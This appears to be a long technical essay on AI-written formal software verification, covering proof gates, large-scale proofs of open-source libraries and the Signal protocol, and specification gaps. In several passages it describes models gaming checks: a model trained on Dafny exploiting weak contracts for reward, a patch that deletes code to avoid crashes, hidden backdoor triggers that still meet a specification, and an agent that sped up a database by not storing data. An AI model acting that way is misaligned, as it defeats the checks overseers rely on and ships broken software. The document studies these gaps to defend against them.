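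Many of the programs refused by a gate that requires proofs are correct. The contest site has accepted every program in VeriContest's proof task, and Xie and colleagues have a proof that each one meets its specification. GPT-5.5 proved 139 of the 1,006 programs at the first attempt, so the gate would have refused the other 867 correct programs.

The owner can reduce refusals by allowing more attempts, using a better model or asking a person to finish the proof. The checker applies the same standard to every proof, so it is safe to start with the cheapest option. When Serbanuta and colleagues tried this on their 1,325 theorems, GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, proved 1,146 and Claude Opus 5.5 proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost was $643, compared with $1,792 when Claude Opus 5.5 did everything, although the costs of some Luna sessions were not recorded. The median time per proof rose from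 3 minutes to 32. Because the same standard applies whichever model writes the proof, it is also reasonable to quote the vericoding benchmark's combined 82% for nine models, if the owner is willing to pay for all nine.

A model is sometimes right to refuse a task. Four CLEVER problems were impossible as stated, and two of these depended on unsolved problems in mathematics, including the Collatz conjecture. A model that passed one of these tasks would more likely have found a flaw in the checker than a proof.

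Benchmark scores can also include answers that a gate should reject. In ALGOVERI, Dafny accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's answers, but only 40.3% also passed a review by another model. Some of the answers that failed the review had skipped the proof, for instance by assuming a contradiction, and a gate has to catch these. Others used a simpler algorithm than the description required, such as a union-find data structure without its usual speed-up. A gate would admit these because they meet the specification. It would therefore admit somewhere between 40.3% and 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's programs.

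A success rate also leaves out mistakes in the specification. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful answers by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations of the original specification. If 9% of a gate's own specifications were too weak, about 5 of the 60 programs it released could have valid proofs and still behave in ways that nobody wanted.

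## Proofs for real software: scale and cost

Most benchmark problems fit on a page or two. Operating systems and widely used libraries are much larger, and before language models very few organisations could afford to verify one. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core) written in C. Building it took about two person-years and verifying it took twenty, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the kernel's length as 8,700 lines and its proof's as 200,000. That is about 23 lines of proof for every line of C, and about 435 lines of verified code per person-year of verification. The project was large enough for its engineers to gain considerable experience, but proving still took about ten times as long as design and implementation, according to the team's own retrospective,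 cited by Langley (2026) in *We have proof automation now*.

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published AI-written proofs about software that many people already use.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points. They total 180 million lines of Rocq, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), or about 750,000 lines per entry point on average.

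The project used these libraries' existing fuzz tests instead of writing new specifications. Fuzz tests feed a library semi-random data and check for crashes. Each one has a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Developers had already written the harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzz tests continuously on open-source projects. The theorem covers every input under 64 MB, of which a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction.

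Lim and colleagues, who work at the National University of Singapore and took no part in the project, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into one executable for RISC-V, a processor family with a fairly simple instruction set. It also inserts sanitizers, which are run-time checks that turn an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour into a crash.
2. A tool combines the executable with formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the theorem that the program never crashes.
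3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem for the patched executable, and Claude proves that one.

In outline, the theorem for an executable E is:

for all d, r and m, if |d| < 64 MB, then run(E, d, r, m) ends normally

Here d is the input, r is the operating system's responses, and m is the layout of memory. Ending normally means that the run terminates without memory errors or failed assertions. The 64 MB limit is a setting, but raising it means regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

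The sanitizers make this theorem much stronger. Without them, a C program that reads one byte past the end of an array often keeps running, so a proof that it never crashes would not rule out the error. The sanitizers make the program crash on such a read. Some harnesses also check results. A harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original, so the theorem includes that property too.

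The fourth step could let an untrusted model cheat by deleting most of a parser and calling that a fix, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change. Rocq cannot check whether a patched library still does its job, so anyone relying on one has to trust the audit as well as the proof. The theorem also applies only to the patched version, so anyone who runs the old one still has the bug.

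Claude found hundreds of bugs, because a failed proof attempt often shows where the problem is. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

### Why the proofs are about machine code

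A proof about source code still requires users to trust the compiler. Here the theorem is about the compiled executable, so users don't have to trust the C compiler. If the compiler had introduced an error that could crash the program, the theorem would be false and Claude could not prove it. The proof also covers the C library and start-up code, because the executable contains its own copy of both.

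The remaining trusted base consists of the harness, the models of the processor and of Linux, and Rocq's checker with the platform it runs on. That platform includes the OCaml compiler, because the checker is written in OCaml. But every Rocq user relies on that compiler, so an error in it is more likely to be found than one that affects a single library.

Another advantage is that one model of a processor works for programs in every language. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), the security company Zellic argues that such a model is also simpler than a model of a programming language, and that the method works even for hand-written machine code. zkSecurity describes a project with no compiler, in which AI agents write RISC-V assembly code and prove it correct in Lean.

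The disadvantage is the size of the proofs. A proof about machine code has to work with registers and memory addresses instead of the variables and data types available in C. OpenNET gives a typical figure of 600,000 lines of proof for an executable with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Lim and colleagues count 4,002 lines in cJSON, a small C library that reads and writes the JSON data format. A 600,000-line proof for cJSON would have about 150 lines per line of C.

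A cheaper method is to copy the program into a proof language and verify the copy. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Agents rewrote its C functions in Lean line by line, including the way C's unsigned numbers wrap around past 2⁶⁴. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a function counted only once a second agent had reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The project led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The method is effective at finding bugs, but its guarantee is weaker because only tests connect the copy to the original. If the tests miss a difference, a proof that is valid for the copy may not hold for the original.

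### What the no-crash proofs leave out

Few people run these exact executables. Leip quotes Anthropic and Theorem as saying that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs are instead for RISC-V and musl, a smaller C library, and the model of Linux allows only one thread.

To compare two strings, musl on RISC-V uses 14 instructions, 4 of them branches, while the version that glibc chose on Zellic's x86 test machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Zellic and its partner V12 started work on x86 in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October they had a Lean proof that covers a complete run of one program with glibc. The proof assumes a particular processor and an operating system that grants every request for memory. It doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's main function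 begins. So the method carries over to ordinary computers, but one program under these conditions is far less than 123 libraries.

Lim and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in one fixed order, so the proof covers only that way of using the library. Their example is a small library that can open, read and close a data stream. Its read function wrongly compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream instead of the part that is left. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it. A single read starts at position 0, where the whole stream is left, so the theorem is true and the proof succeeds despite the bug.

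Now suppose another program opens a stream of 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice, as the library permits. The second read starts at position 40 and ends at position 80, which is 16 bytes past the end of the stream. The proof is still valid, but the library has the kind of memory error that the project set out to exclude.

Anthropic and Theorem have published the proofs for 32 of the libraries. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of these and found that, on average, the harness calls 22.1% of the library's public functions. The cJSON harness calls 6.5%. Even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

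Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats the input bytes as a list of instructions, such as opening a stream, reading a given number of bytes, or closing it. It skips any call that the library's rules forbid. Each input then corresponds to one legal way of using the library, and a proof for all inputs would cover every program that follows the rules. Their harnesses call 89.3% of the public functions on average. But the proofs will be harder, because the library's state now carries over from one call to the next, and the prover needs an invariant for it (in the example, that the position never exceeds the size of the stream). They have not proved any of the new harnesses, but have published them as a challenge to others.

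The objection is correct, and a label such as "verified library" would be misleading for most of the 123. But existing fuzz harnesses have an important advantage as specifications. The model could not have shaped them to make its own task easier, because developers had already written them for another purpose. AI agents wrote the new harnesses, so people have to review those before relying on them. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two major cryptography libraries with more than 2,000 public functions each, because a harness for either would be too long to review properly.

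### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

A fuzz test can't express every property that matters. For example, a messaging program can send its secret keys to a stranger without crashing. For properties like secrecy, someone has to write a specification. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind did this for libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

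A person guides an AI agent that writes the specification in Lean. Once the specification is approved, a team of other agents searches for proofs without human help. A proof counts only if it passes the Lean kernel's check against the approved specification, as in a proof gate. The theorems are about machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set, so the C or Rust compiler again doesn't have to be trusted.

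The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people first agree on a secret key, with protection against future quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- Handshake secrecy means that an outsider cannot learn the key that the handshake produces.
- Authentication means that each person is really talking to the other and not to an impostor.
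- Forward secrecy means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security means that after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once new keys have replaced the stolen ones.

The security proofs are of two kinds, symbolic and computational. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption can't be broken and show that an attacker can't get in by intercepting, replaying or combining messages. Computational proofs are closer to reality. They put an upper bound on the chance that an attacker with limited computing power succeeds, usually assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

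Cryptographers often prove such properties for a protocol on paper, but programmers can still make mistakes when they implement it. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect the security of a protocol to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Because the code is unmodified, the guarantee applies to the library users already have.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to trust. They do not cover the app around the protocol code, so they would not rule out a flaw in how a phone stores or displays decrypted messages.

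### lean-zip

The lean-zip project started from nothing instead of verifying existing code. Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote a new version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is, in outline:

decompress(compress(d)) = d

This rules out a serious kind of bug, in which a user compresses a file and later gets back something different. But a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem also covers only data that the library's own compressor produced. Attackers send malformed files that no proper compressor would produce, and kirancodes.me's article describes a 156-byte archive that could crash lean-zip.

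The fuzz-test proofs and lean-zip complement each other. The fuzz-test proofs rule out crashes on every string of bytes, malformed or not, but a program can avoid crashing and still always return the wrong answer. lean-zip's round-trip theorem guarantees the right answer, but only for well-formed data. A specification of the file format could cover both correct output and malformed input. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved the Linux kernel's version of zlib correct against RFC 1950, the published standard for the format.

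Replacing old code with new verified code also requires users to switch to the new library and to trust Lean's compiler and runtime.

### What a proof costs

The proofs of CompCert, a verified C compiler that also predates language models, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The newer proofs are far longer relative to their programs.

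| Software | Author of the proof | Code | Proof | Lines of proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People | C compiler | Rocq | 8 |
| seL4 | People | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 |
| cJSON | Claude | 4,002 lines of C | About 600,000 lines (typical length in the project) | About 150 |

The ratio was a fair measure of the work involved when people wrote every line, but it no longer is. Nobody has to read the cJSON proof, and much of its length comes from working with machine code. The seL4 proof also establishes much more, because it shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while the cJSON proof shows only that one harness never crashes. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a model can now do in a few days what took the seL4 team twenty years of labour.

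*The Prover Is the Judge* allows a better comparison. It describes a project in which a coding agent, supervised by a person, produced 77,700 lines of Ada/SPARK security software, and the verifier discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, according to a summary of the paper, though several critical defects were outside what the proofs covered.

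Agents can still take a long time. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports on parts of liblzma, another compression library. The agents completed 22 proofs in 1,595 sessions over 70 days, or about 73 sessions per proof. The proofs are about C source code, and people kept control of each function's contract. Such a contract, unlike a fuzz-test theorem, applies to every call that meets its precondition, regardless of what ran before it.

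A finished proof still takes computing power to check and to update when the software changes. A theorem about an executable applies only to those exact instructions, so a new version of the library, or even of the compiler, needs a new theorem and at least some new proof. Langley points out that the seL4 team had to structure its proofs carefully to limit this rework, and he hopes cheap automation will make such care less necessary. Very long proofs can also make the checker run out of memory. The liblzma project used a group of agents just to rewrite finished proofs so they would check faster. Lim and colleagues say the fuzz-test method still needs to lower the token cost of generating proofs and allow reuse between libraries that depend on the same code.

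Reading specifications has fallen in cost less than the rest of the work. The 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs are about three times as long as the whole seL4 kernel. Later projects can reuse the processor model, but each new program needs its own specification, and a person takes just as long to check it even if an agent writes the proofs more cheaply.

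## When verified code still does the wrong thing

A proof gate can work correctly and still release a program that nobody wants, because the checker compares the program with its specification, and the specification may not match what people intended. This mismatch is called the specification gap.

### A sorting contract that an empty list satisfies

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of integers, and writes this contract in Dafny:

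```dafny
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires that no element of the result be larger than a later one. The body always returns an empty list, which has no elements in the wrong order, so the program meets its contract. Whoever wrote the contract forgot to require that the result contain the same elements as the input.

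Some obvious repairs leave smaller gaps. The table shows what a program could still return for [3, 1, 3], where the right answer is [1, 3, 3].

| Requirement in addition to order | A result the contract permits |
|---|---|
| None | [] |
| Same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Same length, and every element comes from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Same length, and the same set of different values | [1, 1, 3] |
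| Every value occurs as often as in the input | Only [1, 3, 3] |

In Dafny, the last requirement is `ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)`. A multiset ignores the order of its elements but counts repetitions. With both `ensures` lines, each input has exactly one permitted result.

The contract still does not restrict how the program sorts the list. A program could try every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. Dafny's termination proof guarantees only that the program eventually finishes. The program could also run out of memory by storing all the orderings first, or send a copy of the list to a stranger before sorting it.

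### Four kinds of mistake

A contract's precondition or postcondition can be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each case for a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is absent.

| Mistake | Faulty contract | Consequence at a proof gate |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | The list must not contain duplicates | The program may do anything with a list that has duplicates |
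| Precondition too loose | The list may be in any order | The gate refuses a binary search but admits a slower search through every element |
| Postcondition too strict | The result may not be −1 | No program can meet the contract when the number is absent |
| Postcondition too loose | Any position of the number will do | The program may return 3 for the number 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], where the right answer is 1 |

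A precondition that is too loose or a postcondition that is too strict leads to refusals or slow programs. The other two mistakes, a precondition that is too strict and a postcondition that is too loose, let wrong programs through. If the precondition is so strict that no input satisfies it, every program meets the contract.

Impossible assumptions can be hard to spot. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate the false claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

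Models can write a wrong specification even when they can write the program. Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the problems that GPT-5.3 Codex specified wrongly, 187 had comparable Python results, and the model had solved 153 of those in Python. All three models now have stronger successors.

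### An author who looks for the gap

An honest programmer who wants to sort a list will sort it, even if the contract also permits an empty result. Many gaps in contracts therefore do no harm in ordinary use. But an untrusted model may deliver the worst program the contract permits, so these same gaps can be dangerous.

A model can exploit weak contracts without being malicious. Tan trained one to pass Dafny's verifier, and it exploited them because that earned it rewards. To remove tasks with such contracts, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the vericoding benchmark for faithfulness to the original problem, for giving away the solution, and for difficulty. Only 1,149 passed, although some of the others may have failed just because they were too easy.

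*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* gives an example involving one of the project's verified programs, which checks proofs that a logical formula has no solution. The specification requires that whenever the program accepts a proof, the formula has no solution, but it does not restrict when the program may reject a proof. A hostile author could therefore add a hidden trigger that makes the program reject valid proofs, or make it copy its input to an extra output channel, and the program would still provably meet its specification.

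After some repairs, the gates stopped every attack that the project had planted, but they could not stop these two backdoors, because neither breaks a rule. The project did not build either backdoor; this conclusion follows from the wording of the theorem and a list of what each gate checks. The remedy is to strengthen the specification, for example by adding a second theorem that the program accepts every valid proof, and to make a separate argument about hidden outputs.

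The problem is worse if the untrusted model also writes the specification. As *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) points out, the proof then shows only that the code meets whatever specification the model wrote. Mistakes in existing code can also mislead the model. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models on incorrect programs. When a model's specification let the incorrect program pass, the program's mistake had misled the model in more than half of the cases (82% for GPT-5.5). In most of the other cases, the specification was too weak.

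### Accepted, bound and faithful

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that the word "verified" combines three separate properties:

- Acceptance means that the verifier accepts the program and its proof.
- Binding means that the proof refers to the specification. Their test for Dafny requires at least one postcondition that names a predicate or function from a separate specification file.
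- Fidelity means that the specification captures what the user asked for.

They illustrate the difference with a program that should return the largest element of a list. If the method has no postcondition, Dafny can accept it even though the specification file contains a good definition of "largest" that nothing refers to. The proof is accepted but not bound. If the postcondition refers to a definition that requires only a non-negative number, the method may return 0 for [5, 3, 7]. That proof is accepted and bound, but the specification is not faithful.

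To measure binding, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote ten solutions to each problem in three sets of programming exercises. The last two columns of the table show shares of the accepted solutions.

| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | With any postcondition | Bound to the specification |
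|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the prompt, whose example has test cases but no postcondition. Dafny assumes the test cases are true during verification and checks them when the program runs. For most solutions, Dafny had therefore proved that the program terminates and performs no illegal operations, such as reading outside a list, but had proved nothing about the result.

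Vempaty and colleagues warn that an unbound proof is not necessarily empty. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` determines the result completely, but it fails their test because it doesn't refer to anything in the specification file. A postcondition that refers to a predicate passes, even if the predicate is always true. The column for solutions with any postcondition is therefore better evidence of what was missing. About 95% of the accepted HumanEval solutions had no postcondition.

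Most of these programs were still correct. Of the HumanEval solutions without a postcondition, 94% passed the tests, compared with 80% of the 86 solutions with one. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so this doesn't show that writing postconditions makes programs worse. The evidence that most of these programs were correct came from the tests, not the proof.

A proof gate can also secure binding by forming the theorem from its own copy of the specification, but this does not secure fidelity. Vempaty and colleagues tested fidelity on their own system, VCG, in which one agent writes the specifications and every accepted proof must be bound. VCG produced 1,080 fully verified Rust solutions to a set of basic exercises, of which 124 (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On LeetCode problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 verified solutions (14.8%) failed.

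Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust, the tests or resource limits, so the figures are not exact rates of faulty specifications. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode solutions that passed the tests, only 535 (41%) also passed checks of the specification. The other programs may well be correct, but their proofs show only that they meet the wrong specification.

### Right answers that come too late

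AxDafny's verified solutions, by contrast, failed only by running out of time or memory. Breen and colleagues report sharply different results for easy and medium problems.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

Only 12% of the verified medium solutions passed, compared with 43% of the easy ones. Breen and colleagues had prepared the specifications in advance, so AxDafny did not write its own. They used a model to compare all 250 specifications with the original problems and corrected the 14 that it flagged. The specifications covered the results well but generally did not cover the running time.

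A contract can also limit the number of steps a program takes, using a counter that exists only in the proof. But an untrusted author could leave the counter out of the slowest part of the program, so a trusted tool would have to insert it.

### Running a contract on good and bad outputs

Running a contract before it goes into a gate is one way to look for gaps in it. Xie and colleagues built a tool called Post2Exe that turns a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program. The program takes an input and a possible output, and returns true if the postcondition permits that output. It should return true for correct outputs and false for incorrect ones.

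The correct outputs come from a verified reference program. To get incorrect outputs, Xie and colleagues had a model write five plausible but faulty versions of each program, used another tool to make small changes to the code, and altered correct outputs directly. This produced a median of 2,610 incorrect outputs per problem.

Post2Exe could convert 85% of the postconditions in VeriContest into executable code. People had to check the rest, such as those that refer to infinitely many values. Testing exposed 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs, even though experts had reviewed the specifications. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a list, but its postcondition accepted [−9, −8].

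Testing a specification requires bad outputs, because a postcondition that is always true accepts every good output. In Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications accepted everything they should for 76.6% of the problems. The rate fell to 57.8% when the specifications also had to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of those test cases came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs.

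Tests cover only some inputs and outputs, however. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what such tests miss. They made 943 contracts that each differed from a correct one in a known way, and their tests caught 82% of them. The tests caught 391 of the 394 preconditions that were too strict, but only 334 of the 415 postconditions that were too loose, missing about one in five. A hostile author could search for that kind of gap.

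The gate's owner can run the same search first. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) gives a model a task description and a deliberately weakened contract, and asks for a short Rust expression that meets the contract but not the description. For the sorting contract, an empty list would qualify. If the search finds a bad program that verifies, the contract has a gap. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the contract has no gap, because the untrusted model may be better at searching.

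### Comparing a contract with a reference

Unlike tests, a proof that two contracts are equivalent covers every input and output. Let P and Q be the precondition and postcondition of the new contract, and P₀ and Q₀ those of a reference contract. Wang and colleagues check four implications:

P₀ ⇒ P  Q ⇒ Q₀  P ⇒ P₀  Q₀ ⇒ Q

If P₀ ⇒ P and Q ⇒ Q₀ hold, every program that meets the new contract also meets the reference. These two implications matter most for safety. The other two show that the new contract is no stricter than the reference.

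In one example, a program has to return the shortest list from a collection of lists. A model's contract required the result to have the right length, but not to come from the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], a program that returns [9] satisfies the contract. Checking whether the model's contract Q implies the intended contract Q₀ exposes the gap, because the implication fails.

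Wang and colleagues applied this comparison to 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted with model-written contracts. They also ran tests and checked whether any contract was trivial. Only 42.3% of the programs passed every check. About 24% had a contract that failed a test or was provably trivial. For a further 29%, the only sign of trouble was that Verus failed to prove one of the implications. Some of those contracts may be fine, because a failed proof does not show that an implication is false. The five models used were also well behind today's best.

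The CLEVER benchmark relies on equivalence proofs, and *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* criticises it for more than its faulty reference specifications. CLEVER's theorem has the form

for all f: (for all x, P(f, x)) ⇔ (for all x, Q(f, x))

Here f is a program, x an input, P the model's specification and Q the reference. If no program can meet P and none can meet Q, then "f meets P" and "f meets Q" are both false for every f, so the equivalence is true however different the two specifications are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. The audit recommends comparing P and Q separately for each input, or requiring an example of a program that meets each specification.

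A small slip can make a specification impossible to meet. For instance, someone who means "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" might write "the list is not empty, and the result is its largest element". The second version is false for an empty list, whatever the program returns. Of the 80 flawed references in CLEVER, 15 had this error.

Trying to prove programs correct revealed only about half of the flawed references. Claude verified a program for 34 of the 81, including 13 of the 17 where the mistake weakened the specification but only 21 of the other 64. Attempting a proof is therefore least likely to reveal a mistake that leaves out a requirement.

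Equivalence checks also need a reference, and an owner who already has a correct specification doesn't need another. Comparing two specifications written separately from the same description can still help, because a difference between them may reveal an ambiguity for the owner to settle. But if the same model writes both, it may make the same mistake twice, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* acknowledges this weakness in its own reviews. Asking for more versions doesn't resolve ambiguity either. For 105 CLEVER problems, Claude wrote 290 alternative specifications, and only 15 were provably equivalent to the reference.

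### Translating a contract back into plain language

An owner who can't read Dafny or Lean could ask a model to explain the contract in plain language, then compare the explanation with the original request. A system called Clover uses a related method, checking whether the code, the formal contract and the written description agree, as Tan explains.

Models are not reliable enough to make this comparison alone. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Codex to judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed tests, and it approved 49. Seeing the code may also make a judge more lenient. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model gave accepted contracts an average of 0.93 out of 1 for agreement with the program, but 0.78 for agreement with the reference contract. Producing the explanation from the contract alone is therefore safer.

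Even an accurate explanation can fail to reveal a gap in a contract. "The method returns a list in ascending order" correctly describes the faulty sorting contract, but many readers would take it to mean that the method sorts the input. "The method may return an empty list for any input" is equally accurate and much more useful. Besides a summary, the owner should ask for the worst behaviour that the contract permits.

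### Human review

The owner still has to decide whether the contract is right, but people make mistakes here too. Experts had reviewed the 60 faulty postconditions that Post2Exe caught, and about half of CLEVER's human-written references are wrong. Tan cites research that found substantial error rates even among experts judging whether formal and informal statements match.

Published standards contain errors as well. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found a misplaced parenthesis in a definition from SMT-LIB, the standard language for SMT solvers. Another SMT-LIB definition, if taken literally, differed from the solver Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

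Automatic checks can make review easier by giving people specific cases to judge. Spotting what is missing from a formula takes some skill, but anyone can see that [9] is not in a collection that contains only [1, 2] and [3].

Wang and colleagues used automatic checks to select 61 of their 762 reference contracts for review, and reviewers found probable faults in 36 of the 61. The team then repaired one reference contract by restoring a missing guarantee. Ten of the eleven model-written contracts that had failed the comparison with the old version were equivalent to the corrected one.

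## Parts of a task that no specification captures

The owner of a weak contract can usually repair it by adding the missing condition. But nobody knows how to write some requirements in a formal language, and others would take more work to formalize than it is worth.

### Why some requirements have no formal statement

People often can't say exactly what they want. Suppose a pharmacy asks for an ordering screen that is easy to use. Staff can tell a good screen from a bad one by trying both, but no formula about the program's inputs and outputs captures the difference. Keles compares a program's database to a car's engine, which engineers can describe precisely, and its user interface to the car's seat, which depends on general guidelines, customers' demands and taste.

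The same problem can affect software that looks purely technical. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes several years of work on a formal specification of PDF. PDF has a well-maintained written standard and many working readers. But people tend to blame the reader when a document won't open, so every reader repairs faulty documents in a slightly different way. In a large collection of files, some are clearly good and some are clearly malicious, but nobody can classify most of them. The finished specification matched neither what existing readers do nor an agreed view of what they should do.

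Other requirements concern the world outside the program. A hospital may want software that calculates a dose that is safe for the patient. Whether a dose is safe depends on the patient's body, and the program has only a few numbers about that. The specification therefore has to replace "safe" with a rule, such as this invented one, with the dose in milligrams and the weight in kilograms:

dose = min(5 × weight, 400)

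Now suppose a nurse enters the weight of a 40-kilogram patient in pounds. The program receives 88, calculates 440 and applies the limit of 400, which is twice the 200 milligrams the patient should get. The program has still met its specification. Even 200 milligrams might harm someone whose kidneys work badly. The hospital could add a kidney measurement to the rule, but only medical evidence could show that the new rule is safe. In *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, Fedorin (2026) argues that for most software, whether a specification is faithful depends on the outside world, so a better programming language can't settle it.

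The last reason parts of a task go unspecified is that specifying them can take too much work. Suppose an office needs a script, once, to merge spreadsheets from twelve branches that all write dates and missing values differently. A full specification would have to describe every convention and the right result for each, so it could easily be longer than the script. The manager can check the single report by reading it. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that verification would be hard to justify partly because real programs are complex to specify and keep changing.

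Even a small component can require many decisions. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove anything about it, the owner has to decide which property matters (such as memory safety, or items leaving in the order they arrived), which operations count as indivisible, and whether a request for memory can fail.

### Requirements that nobody has written down

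Many requirements have no formal statement only because nobody has written one. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database still passed every test. The missing requirement is easy to state. After a program stores a value under a name, reading that name must return the value until someone changes or deletes it.

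Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about such faults, where software breaks an implicit rule of how it should work. These faults rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. Once such a bug is found, developers can add the rule it broke to the specification.

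Sometimes a published standard already contains the rule an owner needs to specify. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found thirteen vulnerabilities that had escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in code without proofs. One was a missing check that is mandatory for X25519, a method for agreeing on a secret key. Two others violated FIPS 204, a standard for digital signatures. An owner should look for published requirements like these before concluding that part of a task is impossible to specify.

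Galois lists compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels as systems that suit formal specification. These systems have a clear boundary, their users broadly agree on what should happen there, and their specifications change little when the code changes. Galois hypothesizes that once a system has a good specification, the only obstacle to verifying it is the expense. By that standard, enough money would make it possible to verify GCC, a widely used compiler, but not a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is.

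### Partial specifications

A partial specification states some of what people want and leaves the rest open. For the pharmacy's ordering program, let L be a list of permitted network addresses. One partial specification is:

for every run of the program and every message m it sends, destination(m) ∈ L

A proof of this rules out the software secretly sending a copy of the customers' prescriptions to a stranger's server, but it doesn't show whether the screen is easy to use. Each of the earlier examples has properties like this one.

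| What people want | Why there is no full specification | What a proof could still cover |
|---|---|---|
| An ordering screen that is easy to use | Nobody can define it | The program never crashes and never sends data to an unlisted address |
| A dose that is safe for the patient | It depends on the patient's body | The program never orders more than the stated maximum |
| One correct report from twelve spreadsheets | Stating it costs more than the script | The script never changes the original files |

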